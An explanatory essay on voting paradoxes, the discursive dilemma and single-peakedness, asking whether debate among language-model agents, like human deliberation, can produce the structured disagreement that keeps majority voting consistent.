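# Deliberation before voting: can debate among language-model agents avoid the paradoxes of aggregation?

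## Voting paradoxes and debate between language models

Social choice theory, a branch of economics and political theory, studies how a group can turn its members' views into one decision. Its best-known results show that majority voting can leave a group with inconsistent views even when each member's views are consistent, and that no other reasonable voting rule avoids this problem for every combination of members' views. Theorists of deliberative democracy, who hold that citizens should reason together before they vote, reply that discussion changes people's views and may do so in a way that prevents the inconsistency.

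Since 2023, researchers have built groups in which several copies of a language model answer a question, read one another's answers, revise their own and then vote. This procedure, called multi-agent debate, follows broadly the same steps that deliberative theorists recommend, but it may not have the same benefits.

In social choice theory, a profile is the full list of the members' rankings, or of their yes/no judgments, that goes into a vote. An aggregation rule is a procedure that turns a profile into one group ranking or one set of group judgments. Majority voting is an aggregation rule, and so is letting one member decide everything.

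### Two ways for majorities to go wrong

The Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician, found the older of the two problems. Suppose that three voters rank three options, a, b and c:

| Voter | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | b | c |
| 2 | b | c | a |
| 3 | c | a | b |

Voters 1 and 3 prefer a to b, voters 1 and 2 prefer b to c, and voters 2 and 3 prefer c to a. The group therefore prefers a to b, b to c, and c to a, each by two votes to one. This pattern is called a Condorcet cycle. List (2017) remarks in *Democratic Deliberation and Social Choice* that we would call a person with such preferences irrational, yet nobody in the group has them.

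A cycle also lets whoever sets the agenda choose the winner, because the option held back until the last round wins. If a meets b first and the winner meets c, then c wins. If b meets c first, a wins, and if c meets a first, b wins.

The second problem concerns yes/no judgments on connected claims. Three members judge p, q, and the conjunction "p and q":

| Member | p | q | p and q |
|---|---|---|---|
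| 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | yes | no | no |
| 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Every row except the last is consistent. A majority accepts p and a majority accepts q, but a majority rejects "p and q". This is the discursive dilemma, which legal scholars first noticed in courts with several judges. Let p be "there was a valid contract" and q be "the defendant breached it", so that the defendant is liable only if both hold. The defendant wins if the judges vote directly on liability, but loses if they vote on p and q separately and derive the verdict from those results.

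*Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) gives a starker example. Three employees who own their firm must decide whether to forgo a pay rise and spend the money on a safety device. They agree that the sacrifice is worthwhile only if the danger is serious, the device is effective and the loss is bearable, but each doubts a different one of these premises. Each premise therefore passes by two votes to one, yet all three employees vote against the sacrifice because each doubts one of the conditions for it.

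### What the theorems assume

The economist Kenneth Arrow showed in 1951 that, with three or more options, neither majority voting nor any other rule for combining rankings can meet five conditions that look modest. In List's statement of them, the rule must accept every possible profile of rankings (universal domain), and it must return a proper ranking, free of cycles. If every member prefers x to y, the group must too. The group's ranking of x and y must depend only on how the members rank those two, whatever they think of some third option. Finally, no fixed member may dictate the result. Majority voting does meet all five conditions when there are only two options.

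Arrow's theorem is closely tied to Condorcet's example. Livson and Prokopenko (2025), in *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox*, prove that a rule satisfying all of Arrow's conditions except the ban on cycles must sometimes produce a cycle through every available option, which leaves no overall ranking.

List and Pettit proved a counterpart for judgments. They too require universal domain, which means that the rule must accept any profile in which each member's judgments are consistent, settle every question and include whatever follows from them. They add anonymity, which means that it doesn't matter who holds which view, and systematicity, which means that two propositions with the same supporters get the same verdict. If the agenda contains p, q, "p and q" and "not (p and q)", no rule with these three properties always yields group judgments that meet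 the same conditions as the members' own.

The proof uses the table above, where two members accept p, two accept q, and two accept "not both". Under anonymity and systematicity, only the number of supporters matters, so the group must accept all three propositions or none. Accepting all three is a contradiction. If the group accepts none, it must accept "p and q", because it has not accepted "not both" and must leave no question open. But p follows from "p and q", and the group has not accepted p. For larger odd groups, List and Pettit add pairs of members whose votes cancel out, and for even groups they construct a tie between the conjunction and its negation. The argument doesn't assume majority voting, so it also covers two-thirds thresholds and similar rules.

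Systematicity is the condition most open to attack, as List and Pettit concede. It is hard to see why a verdict on a conclusion should ignore what the members think of the premises. But the problem remains after some loosening. In *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, Dietrich and List (2026) prove an impossibility result for a different set of six conditions, which again includes universal domain. The result covers numerical estimates as well as yes/no answers and applies whenever three or more questions constrain one another.

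Deliberation is meant to relax that shared condition. Three voters can rank three options in 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 ways, and only 12 of these profiles produce a cycle. Three members can judge p and q in 64 ways, and only 6 of these produce the dilemma. On all the remaining profiles, majority voting gives a consistent result and meets every other condition in the two theorems, so the group could keep using it if something prevented the profiles that produce a cycle or the dilemma. A limit on which profiles can occur is called a domain restriction, and under a suitable one the impossibility results no longer apply.

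Discussion before the vote might limit people's preferences enough to prevent cycles. *Two Concepts of Agreement* (List, 2002) describes the most hopeful version, taken from the political theorist Jon Elster, in which rational discussion would tend to make everyone's preferences the same, leaving nothing to aggregate. List doubts this, because people can agree on every fact about a new factory's effects on the environment and still disagree about whether the jobs are worth it. But weaker patterns than unanimity also prevent cycles, notably single-peakedness, in which all rankings fit one left-to-right order of the options. People may arrive at such a pattern through meta-agreement, which means agreeing on what their disagreement is about.

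List considers the objection that we should not accept a voting rule that works only for convenient profiles, just as an engineer would not design a house that stands only in good weather. He answers that no house withstands every earthquake, and that British builders reasonably ignore Californian building standards, so the rule should be judged by how probable the bad cases are. If he is right, and his answer seems fair, the case for majority voting depends on an empirical claim about how discussion affects the particular voters in question.

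The other ways to escape the paradoxes give up something else. A group can let one member settle the hard cases, vote only on agreed premises and deduce the rest, require a supermajority and leave some questions open, accept inconsistency, or ask for ratings instead of rankings.

### How language models debate

*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) set the pattern for debate among language-model agents. An agent here is one running copy of a model with its own record of the conversation. The standard procedure has four steps.

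1. Each agent answers the question independently, with its reasoning.
2. A program copies the other agents' answers into each agent's prompt.
3. Each agent writes an updated answer in the light of what it has read. Steps 2 and 3 then repeat for a set number of rounds, or until the agents agree.
4. The program counts the final answers and returns the most common one.

One of their illustrations is a school problem about the total number of gems in a treasure chest with 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One agent began with 225 and the other with the correct answer, 595. After reading the second agent's solution, the first corrected its number of rubies but got the number of emeralds wrong and answered 560. In the next round it said it agreed with 595. Its final message contains no new calculation, so a reader cannot tell whether it had found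 its mistake or was only deferring to the other agent.

Du and colleagues mostly used three agents and two rounds of debate, with the version of ChatGPT available at the time. On arithmetic problems, the debating agents scored about 82%, compared with 69% for a vote on the agents' first answers without debate. The debating agents almost always converged on one answer, so there was rarely any disagreement for a final vote to settle.

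Later researchers have varied nearly every step, though some choices are much more common than others. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, Oriol and colleagues, 2026) surveys 141 studies from 2023 to 2025, which contain 151 distinct designs. In 72% of the designs every agent can read every other agent's messages, and 86% pass messages on word for word. In about 82% of designs, all the agents in a debate run on the same underlying model, although more than half the designs give them different personas, such as a doctor and a lawyer, or an advocate and a critic. A separate judge model makes the final decision in 39% of designs. Of the 97 designs that specify how the final answer is reached, 46% use a majority vote and 21% have the agents continue until they are unanimous. Motger and colleagues conclude that convention explains the dominant design more than systematic comparison does.

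### Why the paradoxes carry over

Both theorems concern functions from profiles to group views, so they do not depend on the voters being human. A program that collects the outputs of five agents and returns one result is such a function. Dietrich and List mention combining inputs from several AI agents as an example of their problem.

In the most common use of debate, agents answer one mathematics question and a program picks the most frequent answer. The agents submit no rankings, so no cycle can appear. *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (Tillmann, 2025) treats the agents' solutions as preferences and infers from Arrow's theorem that no optimal way of deciding among them exists, which goes too far for this use. The group may well choose a wrong answer, but that error is not a voting paradox.

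The paradoxes return when the task has more structure. Agents often serve as evaluators that rank several candidate texts, and three evaluators with the rankings in the first table above will produce a cycle. A panel of agents reviewing a contract dispute can accept that the contract was valid, accept that it was breached and reject liability. Numerical estimates can also conflict. In an example from Dietrich and List, three experts estimate a country's output per worker, its number of workers and its total output, and each expert's figures multiply correctly. The median estimates are 106,000 euros, 26 million workers and 2,900 billion euros, but 106,000 times 26 million is 2,756 billion. A program that took medians from three forecasting agents could return figures that are inconsistent in the same way.

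*From Debate to Deliberation* (2026) describes a procedure for discussion between language-model agents. Citing Arrow, the paper claims only that the discussion will end, not that the aggregation is optimal. When the procedure has to force a decision, it attaches a minority report.

Copies of one model may disagree from the start, so using them does not necessarily avoid voting paradoxes. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, had seven models choose repeatedly between pairs of items, varying the wording of the prompt and the order of the items. In one task, a runaway car must hit one of two people. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete, which is a Condorcet cycle within a single model.

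Random error around one ranking could not account for the inconsistencies. A mixture of several internally consistent rankings often predicted the choices better. The researchers estimated that GPT-OSS 20B's choices in the car task mixed the equivalent of nearly four rankings. The choices of Google's Gemma 4 31B reflected just one in that task, but about three when it judged which of two jokes was funnier. These estimates describe patterns of choice and do not show what happens inside the model. Still, they suggest that three copies of a model can vote much like three people with different priorities.

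The agents' initial rankings may produce a majority cycle, and debate will change those rankings. A cycle can disappear in two ways. The agents may come to judge the options by the same consideration while keeping different favourites, which is what deliberative theorists hope for among people. Or they may all adopt one ranking because each defers to the rest. Majority voting is then trivially consistent, and if the agents share a mistake, they will vote unanimously for a ranking that rests on it. Counting cycles before and after a debate doesn't show which of these happened.

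Early results suggest that debate may only make agents alike, rather than change their preference profile in the way that makes majority voting safe. Du and colleagues found their agents rather "agreeable", and got better final answers from prompts that made them more stubborn. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) reports on 1,980 five-agent discussions of 12 topics taken from citizens' assemblies. The agents matched human groups on the quality of the process, but made only small gains on an index of how well a group reasons together. Those gains came mostly on tractable questions and seldom on ethically contested ones.

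## Patterns of disagreement that majority voting can handle

Suppose a town council must choose a speed limit of 20, 30, 40 or 50 mph for a road. One councillor most wants 30. Her second choice may be 20 or 40, but she will presumably prefer 40 to 50, because 50 is further from 30 in the same direction. Her ranking is single-peaked on the order 20, 30, 40, 50, which means that she likes the options less as they get further from her favourite in either direction. Another councillor most wants 20 so that children can play in the street, but his second choice is 50 so that the road is at least useful to drivers. His ranking is not single-peaked on this order, because he prefers 50 to 30 and 40 even though both are closer to his favourite.

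Any strict ranking, taken alone, is single-peaked on some order. As List points out, if the options are lined up from the person's favourite to their least favourite, the ranking falls steadily from left to right. The condition therefore restricts only profiles. A profile is single-peaked if every member's ranking is single-peaked on the same order. List, Luskin and colleagues (2013), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, call such an order a structuring dimension. "Left" and "right" are positions on a line here and need not have political meaning.

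With three options, a strict ranking fits an order unless it puts the middle option last. A profile is therefore single-peaked whenever there is an option that nobody ranks last, because that option can go in the middle. In Condorcet's example, voter 1 ranks c last, voter 2 ranks a last and voter 3 ranks b last, so no option can go in the middle and no order fits.

### Why the median member's favourite wins

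The economist Duncan Black proved in 1948 that single-peakedness prevents cycles. Suppose five councillors have the favourites 20, 20, 30, 40 and 50, and all their rankings are single-peaked on the natural order. The median councillor wants 30. A limit of 30 beats 20 by three votes to two, because the median councillor prefers it and so do the two who want higher limits, whose favourites are even further from 20. It beats 40 or 50 by the same margin, because the two who want 20 also prefer 30 to anything higher. So 30 beats every rival. The argument works for any odd-numbered group, since the median member and everyone on the side away from the rival always form a majority.

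The same argument rules out cycles lower down the group's ranking. If we keep only some of the options, the members' rankings of them still fit the original order, so one of these options must beat all the others. They therefore can't form a cycle, because in a cycle every option loses to another. With an even number of members, there may be ties.

Black's result applies to votes between pairs of options. In the example above, a count of first choices would select 20, with two votes, although three of the five councillors prefer 30 to 20. Multi-agent debates usually end with a count of first choices, so they can miss the median option even when the profile is perfectly single-peaked.

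Single-peakedness also protects against strategic voting, as the economist Hervé Moulin showed in 1980. If the median favourite wins, the councillor who wants 50 cannot raise the result by exaggerating, because he is already above the median, which stays at 30. If he pretends to want 20, the median falls to 20, which he likes even less. The political scientists Penn, Patty and Gailmard challenged this conclusion in 2011. List and colleagues reply that the manipulations the three identified involve departures from single-peaked rankings, so Moulin's theorem stands. A council could avoid these manipulations by asking each member only for a favourite speed and taking the median. Moulin's result covers only votes, so members might still misreport what they know during the discussion.

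### Profiles that nearly fit

One member with an unusual ranking can make a profile fail the test, and *Are there any nicely structured preference profiles nearby?* (2015) reports that real elections almost never pass it. In 1969 the political scientist Richard Niemi suggested instead measuring how close a profile comes. Proximity to single-peakedness, or S, is the largest share of members whose rankings all fit the same order of the options. If the best order fits 60 of 100 members, S is 0.6.

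S cannot fall to zero when all rankings are strict. To build a ranking that fits a given order of k options, start from the bottom. The last place must go to one of the two ends of the line, the next-to-last place to one of the two ends of what remains, and so on until only one option is left. That makes k − 1 choices between two possibilities, so 2^(k−1) of the k! possible rankings fit. By symmetry, each ranking also fits that same share of the possible orders. An order picked at random will therefore fit, on average, a share 2^(k−1)/k! of the members, and the best order must do at least as well as the average. The lower bound is:

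| Number of options (k) | Rankings that fit a given order | All strict rankings | Lowest possible S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 6 | 2/3 |
| 4 | 8 | 24 | 1/3 |
| 5 | 16 | 120 | 2/15 |

An S of 0.67 is about the worst possible score for three options but a high one for five. To compare questions with different numbers of options, List and colleagues subtract the lower bound from S and divide the difference by its largest possible value, which gives a scale from 0 to 1. They call the adjustment rough because members who are indifferent between some options can push S below the bound.

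A high S makes a cycle less likely but does not rule it out. Suppose 49 members rank the options a, b, c, another 49 rank them b, c, a, and two rank them c, a, b. The order a, b, c fits everyone except the last two, so S is 0.98. Majority voting still produces a cycle, because a beats b 51 to 49, b beats c 98 to 2, and c beats a 51 to 49. A low S does not guarantee a cycle either. Three members with the rankings a, b, c; c, b, a; and a, c, b have the lowest possible S for three options, but a beats both b and c, and c beats b.

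Examples like the first are unusual among random profiles. List and colleagues generated a million profiles over three options and found that the higher S was, the more often some option beat or tied with every other. According to List's summary of earlier studies, consistent majority preferences are likely even if only 75% of members, or fewer, share an order. With three options, 75% is not far above the minimum of two-thirds. Cycles can also become rare for reasons largely unrelated to S. List reports that if some rankings are even slightly more common than others in a suitable pattern, the probability of a cycle shrinks towards zero as the electorate grows. This result gives little assurance for a panel of only three or five agents.

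With only a few options, a program can find S by trying every order. Five options have only 60 orders, since an order and its reverse count as one. The task gets much harder with more options. The survey *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (2022) lists the underlying problem, finding the fewest voters to remove so that the rest are single-peaked, as NP-complete. Exact methods for NP-complete problems are generally thought to become impractically slow as the problem grows.

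A more basic difficulty with language models is that S assumes each member has a ranking. Asking an agent for a complete ranking in one reply rules out a cycle within that reply. But if the model's choices reflect a mixture of rankings, as the results of Chawla and colleagues suggest, a differently worded prompt might have produced a different ranking. S then describes the replies the researcher happened to collect, and may not describe any stable set of views.

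### The counterpart for yes/no judgments

Judgments on connected propositions need a different condition, because the members do not rank anything. List (2002), in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions*, lines up the members instead of the options. A profile satisfies unidimensional alignment if the members can stand in a row such that, for every proposition, those who accept it are all on one side of those who reject it. The following profile does so, with the members in the order shown:

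| Member | p | q | p and q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | yes | no | no |
| 3 | no | no | no |
| Majority | yes | no | no |

In the contract case, member 1 would hold the defendant liable, member 2 thinks there was a valid contract but no breach, and member 3 thinks there was neither. Members 1 and 3 disagree on every question, but the majority's judgments match member 2's, so they are consistent.

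The supporters of each proposition form a block that starts at one end of the row, and the block includes the middle member exactly when it contains more than half the group. The middle member is therefore always on the winning side, and the group's judgments are just as consistent as hers. With an even number of members, the group accepts whatever both middle members accept, and it leaves a question open only when the vote is tied. List also proves that, on aligned profiles, no other rule that meets anonymity and systematicity gives judgments this good.

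The discursive dilemma violates alignment. Member 3 disagrees with the other two on p, member 2 on q, and member 1 on "p and q". Alignment would require each of the three to stand at an end of the row, which has only two ends.

List suggests that agreement about what is at issue could produce alignment if each member has a position on a common scale and each proposition has a threshold on that scale. For example, judges might differ in how readily they find for a claimant. Those beyond one point on the scale would accept that a contract was valid, and those beyond a further point would also accept that the defendant breached it.

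Alignment is sufficient for consistent majorities but not necessary. If three of five members accept both p and q, a fourth accepts only p and the fifth accepts only q, no way of arranging the members in a row gives alignment. But the majority accepts p, q and "p and q", which is consistent.

Dietrich and List (2010), in *Majority voting on restricted domains*, give several weaker conditions. One orders the propositions instead of the members and requires each member to accept an unbroken stretch of them, as when a pessimist about the climate accepts the gloomiest claims and an optimist the most cheerful. The order can also differ between groups of propositions, so a member may be on the left on social questions and on the right on economic ones. Their most general condition doesn't use an order. It concerns every set of propositions that cannot all be true but would be consistent if any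 one were removed. Each such set must contain two propositions that no member accepts together. Majorities cannot then accept the whole set, because any two majorities share a member, who would have to accept both propositions. The discursive dilemma violates this condition, since each pair from p, q and "not both" has a member who accepts it. For complete rankings, the condition is equivalent to one that the economist Amartya Sen proposed in 1966, which requires that any three options include one that nobody ranks first, one that nobody ranks second, or one that nobody ranks third among the three.

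### Unanimity and chance

If all members have the same ranking, their profile is single-peaked and S is 1. If they all make the same judgments, any row satisfies alignment, because each proposition is accepted by everyone or by no one. A high score after discussion therefore does not by itself show that the discussion organised the disagreement, since the members may no longer disagree.

List and colleagues therefore measure substantive agreement separately. They square the share of members who favour each option and add up the results. If nine councillors all want 30 mph, the index is 1. If three want 20, three want 30 and three want 40, it is 1/3, although S may be 1 in both groups. If S rises but the index doesn't, the members have not simply converged on one favourite. If both rise, such convergence may or may not explain the rise in S. The index uses only first choices, so it can miss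 convergence further down the rankings.

Small panels can also get a perfect score by chance. With three members and three options, S can only be 2/3 or 1, and it is 2/3 only if each member ranks a different option last. That happens in 48 of the 216 possible profiles, so three agents who ranked the options at random would get a perfect score 78% of the time. Alignment is even more likely to occur by chance. When three members judge p and q, it holds in 58 of the 64 possible profiles and fails only in the six that produce the dilemma. A perfect score from one three-agent panel is therefore very weak evidence of anything. A researcher would need many panels, and would have to compare their scores with the scores before discussion and with those expected by chance.

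A group can also have a high score when its members are far apart or wrong. If half a council wants 20 mph and the other half wants 50, the profile can still be single-peaked, and List accepts that preferences may become more single-peaked and more polarised at once. If the median agent is mistaken on a factual question, the majority's answer contains the same mistake.

### Questions with more than one dimension

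Suppose three towns, a, b and c, are equally far from one another, and three officials must decide which town gets a hospital. Each official wants it as near home as possible. The first lives just outside a, on the road to b, and ranks the towns a, b, c. The second lives just outside b, on the road to c, and ranks them b, c, a. The third lives just outside c, on the road to a, and ranks them c, a, b. These are the rankings in Condorcet's example, so the majorities form a cycle.

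Like the councillors, each official has one ideal spot and likes a site less the further it is from there. If the towns lay along a straight road, nobody would rank the middle one last, but in a triangle no town is between the other two. Political scientists often use this spatial model of voters. List and colleagues warn against confusing its assumption with single-peakedness, because the assumption prevents cycles only when the space has one dimension.

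Options judged on two criteria can still fit on a single dimension. If every more expensive option is also safer, for example, the options can be ordered from cheap and risky to expensive and safe. A single dimension may not be enough when the criteria vary independently and members weigh them differently. The economist Dennis Mueller, whom List quotes, found single-peakedness a fairly mild assumption once an issue has a single dimension, but he thought it implausible that issues have only one.

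A higher voting threshold can help in some of these cases. *Aggregation and Social Choice* (Caplin and Nalebuff, 1991) proves that, under certain conditions on voters' preferences, no rival can win 64% of the vote against the option that the average voter likes best. The hospital example does not meet those conditions, since every option loses to another by two votes to one, or 67%. Even where the theorem applies, the average voter's favorite need not win a simple majority against its rivals, and the 64% threshold only prevents them from replacing it.

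Yes/no judgments raise the same difficulty. Whether a contract was valid may be mainly a question of law, and whether the defendant breached it mainly a question of fact. A judge who readily accepts that contracts are valid may be slow to find breaches, so a row that suits the first question may not suit the second. List allows a separate row for each topic only if the topics are logically independent. Here the verdict on liability connects validity and breach, and the judges can still face the discursive dilemma even with a separate row for each.

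## How discussion could produce agreement about what is at issue

Real profiles rarely fit a single order of the options, so deliberative theorists have to explain why discussion would bring them closer to one. The older hope, held by Elster, was that discussion would produce unanimity. List replies that very few organisations decide by consensus; the Quakers are the usual example of a group that does. Moving part of the way towards unanimity may not help much either. List cites the social choice theorist William Gehrlein, who found that Condorcet's problem became rarer as the rankings in a profile grew more alike, but by much less than one might have hoped.

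The political theorist Miller (1992) made the more modest claim that discussion tends to make preferences single-peaked. If so, a democracy that deliberates is less exposed to arbitrary results and strategic voting than one that only counts the preferences people already have. Ten years later, List named the underlying idea meta-agreement and divided it into steps. In *Social choice theory and deliberative democracy*, Dryzek and List (2003) then used it to reconcile social choice theory with deliberative democracy, arguing that the impossibility theorems show why democracy needs discussion, not that democracy is impossible. *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and Coherent Aggregation* (2021) calls this the received view but argues that it needs qualifying.

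Even William Riker, a political scientist who in 1982 used the theorems to attack the idea of a popular will, agreed that voters who share a view of the political dimension will not produce a cycle. But he thought discussion would give them such a view only on minor issues.

Dryzek and List think that discussion helps a group find the considerations that matter to its decision, because people who want to persuade others have to give reasons those others could accept. A councillor who wants a 20 mph limit because he lives on the road is unlikely to convince his colleagues by mentioning his house. He has to talk about safety, and his opponents then have to address safety too.

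### Three steps to a shared dimension

List and colleagues illustrate the process with a choice between coal, gas and wind power.

1. The participants settle on a common dimension. They notice that some sources are cheap but dirty and others clean but expensive, and come to see the choice as a trade-off between cost and the environment.
2. They place the options on it in the same order. Coal is the cheapest and dirtiest, gas is cleaner but costs more, and wind is cleaner and more expensive still.
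3. Each participant finds a favourite and likes the other options less the further they are from it in either direction. Someone who cares mainly about the environment ranks wind first, then gas, then coal.

Someone who cares mainly about cost has the opposite ranking, and someone who favours gas may put either of the others second. The participants still disagree about which source is best, but nobody ranks gas last, so their majorities cannot form a cycle. They can go through these steps without noticing, and a person could go through them alone by thinking about the choice.

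List suggests, with some simplification, that choosing the dimension is a question of values, placing the options on it is often a question of fact, and ranking them by distance is a question of rationality. He expects questions of values to be the hardest to resolve through discussion. For example, people who argue from the public interest may still disagree about whether the environment or economic growth should come first.

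In the energy example, that disagreement is harmless because it is what the dimension measures. Problems arise when people have a further concern. Someone who worries about depending on imported gas may rank both coal and wind above gas, and better information about prices and emissions gives them no reason to stop worrying.

### Structure without understanding

People can also arrive at single-peaked rankings without thinking about the dimension. List and colleagues describe voters who adopt the typical ranking of the politicians they identify with. If the politicians' rankings all fit one order, their supporters' rankings will fit it too, even if the supporters can't say what the order represents. This cue-taking requires much less learning than meta-agreement.

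Cue-taking resembles conformity in that people change their views because of who holds a view rather than the reasons for it. But it need not make everyone alike, since the followers of different politicians keep different rankings. S can therefore rise while substantive agreement stays the same. Meta-agreement would produce the same pattern, so a researcher cannot distinguish it from cue-taking by comparing those measures.

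List and colleagues instead examine which participants change. If meta-agreement is responsible, S should rise most among the participants who learn and think the most, and it should rise more when the issue has a natural dimension. Their data from deliberative polls broadly fit these predictions. The fit with the first prediction is useful evidence against pure cue-taking, but it isn't conclusive, because a participant who learns a lot about energy policy may also learn which party supports which source.

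Voters' rankings may even fit a single order by coincidence. One voter may arrange the parties from left to right and another from libertarian to authoritarian. If the two arrangements happen to match, both voters' rankings will fit the same order, although the voters disagree about what is at issue in the election.

### Where the steps can fail

In *On the elusive notion of meta-agreement*, Ottonelli and Porello (2012) examine what each step requires, starting with two counterexamples by Jonathan Aldred, an early critic of Dryzek and List. In the first, people may agree that hair colour is what matters, but colours cannot be ordered from less to more. In the second, they may agree on hair length, which can be ordered, but one of them may prefer both very short and very long hair to anything in between. Agreeing on a dimension is therefore not enough to make preferences single-peaked.

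Ottonelli and Porello add that the dimension needs two opposed values. Suppose a group agrees only that productivity matters, and agrees on which policies are most productive. Everyone will then favour the most productive policy. For disagreement to remain, some members must be able to defend less productive policies, perhaps because they are fairer. The whole group must also accept that the two values conflict, so that one policy is more productive than another exactly when it is less fair. A single word can also define the dimension if people value it in opposite ways, as a libertarian and a state socialist do with "laissez-faire".

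Agreeing on where the options fall on the dimension is hard, because the members have to mean the same thing by "fair" and expect the same results from each policy. Ottonelli and Porello point out that many political arguments are between people who share a goal but disagree about how to reach it. In the energy example, someone who believes that leaking methane makes gas dirtier than coal may well put gas last, even though they accept that only cost and cleanliness matter.

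Roy and Abou Zeid (2023), in *Meta-agreement and Rational Single-Peaked Preferences*, accept that a group may settle on a dimension and place the options on it, but deny the last step, that rationality then requires single-peaked preferences. They imagine friends choosing a restaurant in Munich who agree that the question is how exotic the food should be. The options, in order, are Bavarian, Japanese-Bavarian and Japanese. A friend who enjoys both cuisines but dislikes the mixture will rank the middle option last. This seems no more irrational than liking pickles on toast and jam on toast, but not both together.

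One such friend can be enough to bring the paradox back. Suppose she ranks the restaurants Bavarian, Japanese, mixed, while a second friend ranks them Japanese, mixed, Bavarian, and a third ranks them mixed, Bavarian, Japanese. The last two rankings fit the agreed order, but the three friends' majority preferences form a cycle.

Defenders of the hypothesis can reply that the first friend is really judging a different issue, whether a combination is unusual, just as someone who likes only very long or very short hair may really care about looking cool. Roy and Abou Zeid answer that a meta-agreement settles which reasons count, but not how to weigh combinations of them. The friend can consider only how exotic and how conventional the food is, and still prefer either quality alone to both at once. Also, if defenders treat every ranking that doesn't fit as proof that the agreement was not real,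 no observation could count against the claim that meta-agreement makes preferences single-peaked.

People with ordinary tastes can also agree on a dimension without having single-peaked preferences. Suppose that coal scores 10 for cheapness and 0 for cleanliness, wind scores 0 and 10, and gas, a poor compromise, scores 2 on each. Someone who gives 55% of the weight to cheapness and 45% to cleanliness will score coal at 5.5, wind at 4.5 and gas at 2. She ranks gas last even though she accepts the agreed dimension and everyone's scores. However, gas can never come first under any weights, so the preferences of people who weigh the scores this way meet Sen's condition and will not produce a cycle, even when they are not single-peaked.

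### Whether meta-agreement is easier than consensus

There are far more single-peaked profiles than unanimous ones, but Ottonelli and Porello think this doesn't show that meta-agreement is easier to reach than unanimity. A group can come to share a ranking without sharing any reasons for it. For example, several kinds of feminists and liberals have supported gender quotas in the name of equality while meaning quite different things by the word. To reach meta-agreement, they would have to settle on one meaning, which could be harder than agreeing on quotas.

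Ottonelli and Porello also think that a group would lose a valuable kind of pluralism if its members stopped disagreeing about what words such as "equality" mean, even if they still ranked the policies differently. Mandatory maternity leave, for example, can look fair on one idea of gender equality and deeply unfair on another. The need for two opposed values also turns differences into conflicts. Someone in the middle may have a distinct view of her own, but the others will treat it as a compromise between theirs.

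Their last complaint is about the charge of irrationality. A group cannot tell whether its members agree about what "fair" means until they rank the options. If one member's ranking then doesn't fit, the natural explanation is that she meant something else by the word. But a defender of the three steps who assumes the group has already completed the first two must call her irrational instead.

List has a good answer to the charge that meta-agreement demands too much. He defines it as a matter of degree, and since majority voting does not need perfect structure, a few members can keep using "fair" in their own way. Weaker conditions such as Sen's would also be enough, though List concedes that theorists have concentrated on single-peakedness partly because it is easier to explain how discussion would produce it. The weaker conditions therefore help to defend majority voting but give little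 support to the three-step explanation.

The answer on pluralism is less complete. John Dryzek and Simon Niemeyer describe the shared dimension as provisional and open to challenge, and it need only cover the decision at hand. Ottonelli and Porello object that people should be able to hold different outlooks at the same time, not just replace one shared outlook with another. How much this matters probably depends on the decision. A council loses little by treating a speed limit as a trade-off between safety and journey times, but a parliament that reduced gender equality to one trade-off would leave out much of what its members disagree about.

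The charge of irrationality is easier to avoid. List and colleagues could say only that people who share a dimension tend to rank options by distance, without claiming that reason compels them to. Evidence could support or refute this claim about behaviour. Ottonelli and Porello accept that discussion may make preferences more single-peaked, but deny that meta-agreement is a plausible or attractive explanation, so a rise in S after discussion would not prove them wrong.

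### Why judgments cannot change one at a time

Yes/no judgments raise a further difficulty. List (2011), in *Group communication and the transformation of judgments*, considers every possible rule that could link the members' judgments before a discussion to their judgments after it. Such a rule might describe careful reasoning, indoctrination or a group in which nobody listens. He sets out five conditions that seem reasonable at first:

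- The rule works for any consistent and complete judgments that the members may start with.
- The members' judgments after the discussion are also consistent and complete.
- If all the members start with the same judgments on everything, they keep them.
- Each member's own initial judgments make a difference to their final ones in at least one case.
- Each member's final judgment on a proposition depends only on what the members initially thought of that proposition, and it does so in the same way for every proposition.

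List proves that, for connected propositions such as p, q and "p and q", the only rule that satisfies all five conditions is one under which nobody changes their mind.

The discursive dilemma shows part of the problem. If each judge in the contract example deferred to the majority on each question, all three would hold the inconsistent views that previously only the group held.

The full proof treats discussion as a problem of aggregation. Each member has to turn everyone's initial judgments into one consistent set of their own, as an aggregation rule does for a group. An earlier impossibility theorem shows that, under the conditions about inputs, outputs, existing agreement and separate propositions, such a rule can only copy one fixed person. Every member must therefore have a permanent "opinion leader". The fourth condition requires that a member's own initial judgments sometimes matter,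 so each member must be their own leader and keep their initial judgments.

Since people sometimes change their minds, at least one condition must fail, and List considers relaxing each in turn. If the members' judgments already satisfy unidimensional alignment, they can all safely defer to the majority, but then the discussion starts with the structure it was supposed to create. If members may leave questions open, each can only keep the beliefs shared by everyone in some fixed group of peers, so nobody comes to believe anything new. If members' own judgments need not matter, they can follow opinion leaders, but that is not what deliberative theorists have in mind. Dropping the condition about existing agreement does not help, because the theorem still holds without it under slightly stronger assumptions about how the propositions are connected.

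The remaining requirement is to treat each proposition separately. List concludes that effective discussion must deal with connected propositions together. He compares this with the view of the philosophers Pierre Duhem and W. V. Quine that scientists cannot test a hypothesis in isolation from the theory around it. The judges could, for example, adopt the majority's view on the contract and the breach, then work out liability from those answers. All three would hold the defendant liable, and their judgments would be consistent.

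Under this solution, the outcome depends on the order of the questions. If the judges started with liability, they would reject it, then accept that there was a contract, and have to infer that there was no breach. The solution also rewards dishonesty. The judge who believes there was a contract but no breach could prevent a finding of liability by pretending to doubt the contract too, because a majority would then deny that there was one. List considers this a fundamental trade-off because, under a broad range of conditions, a discussion that excludes such manipulation will leave everyone's views unchanged.

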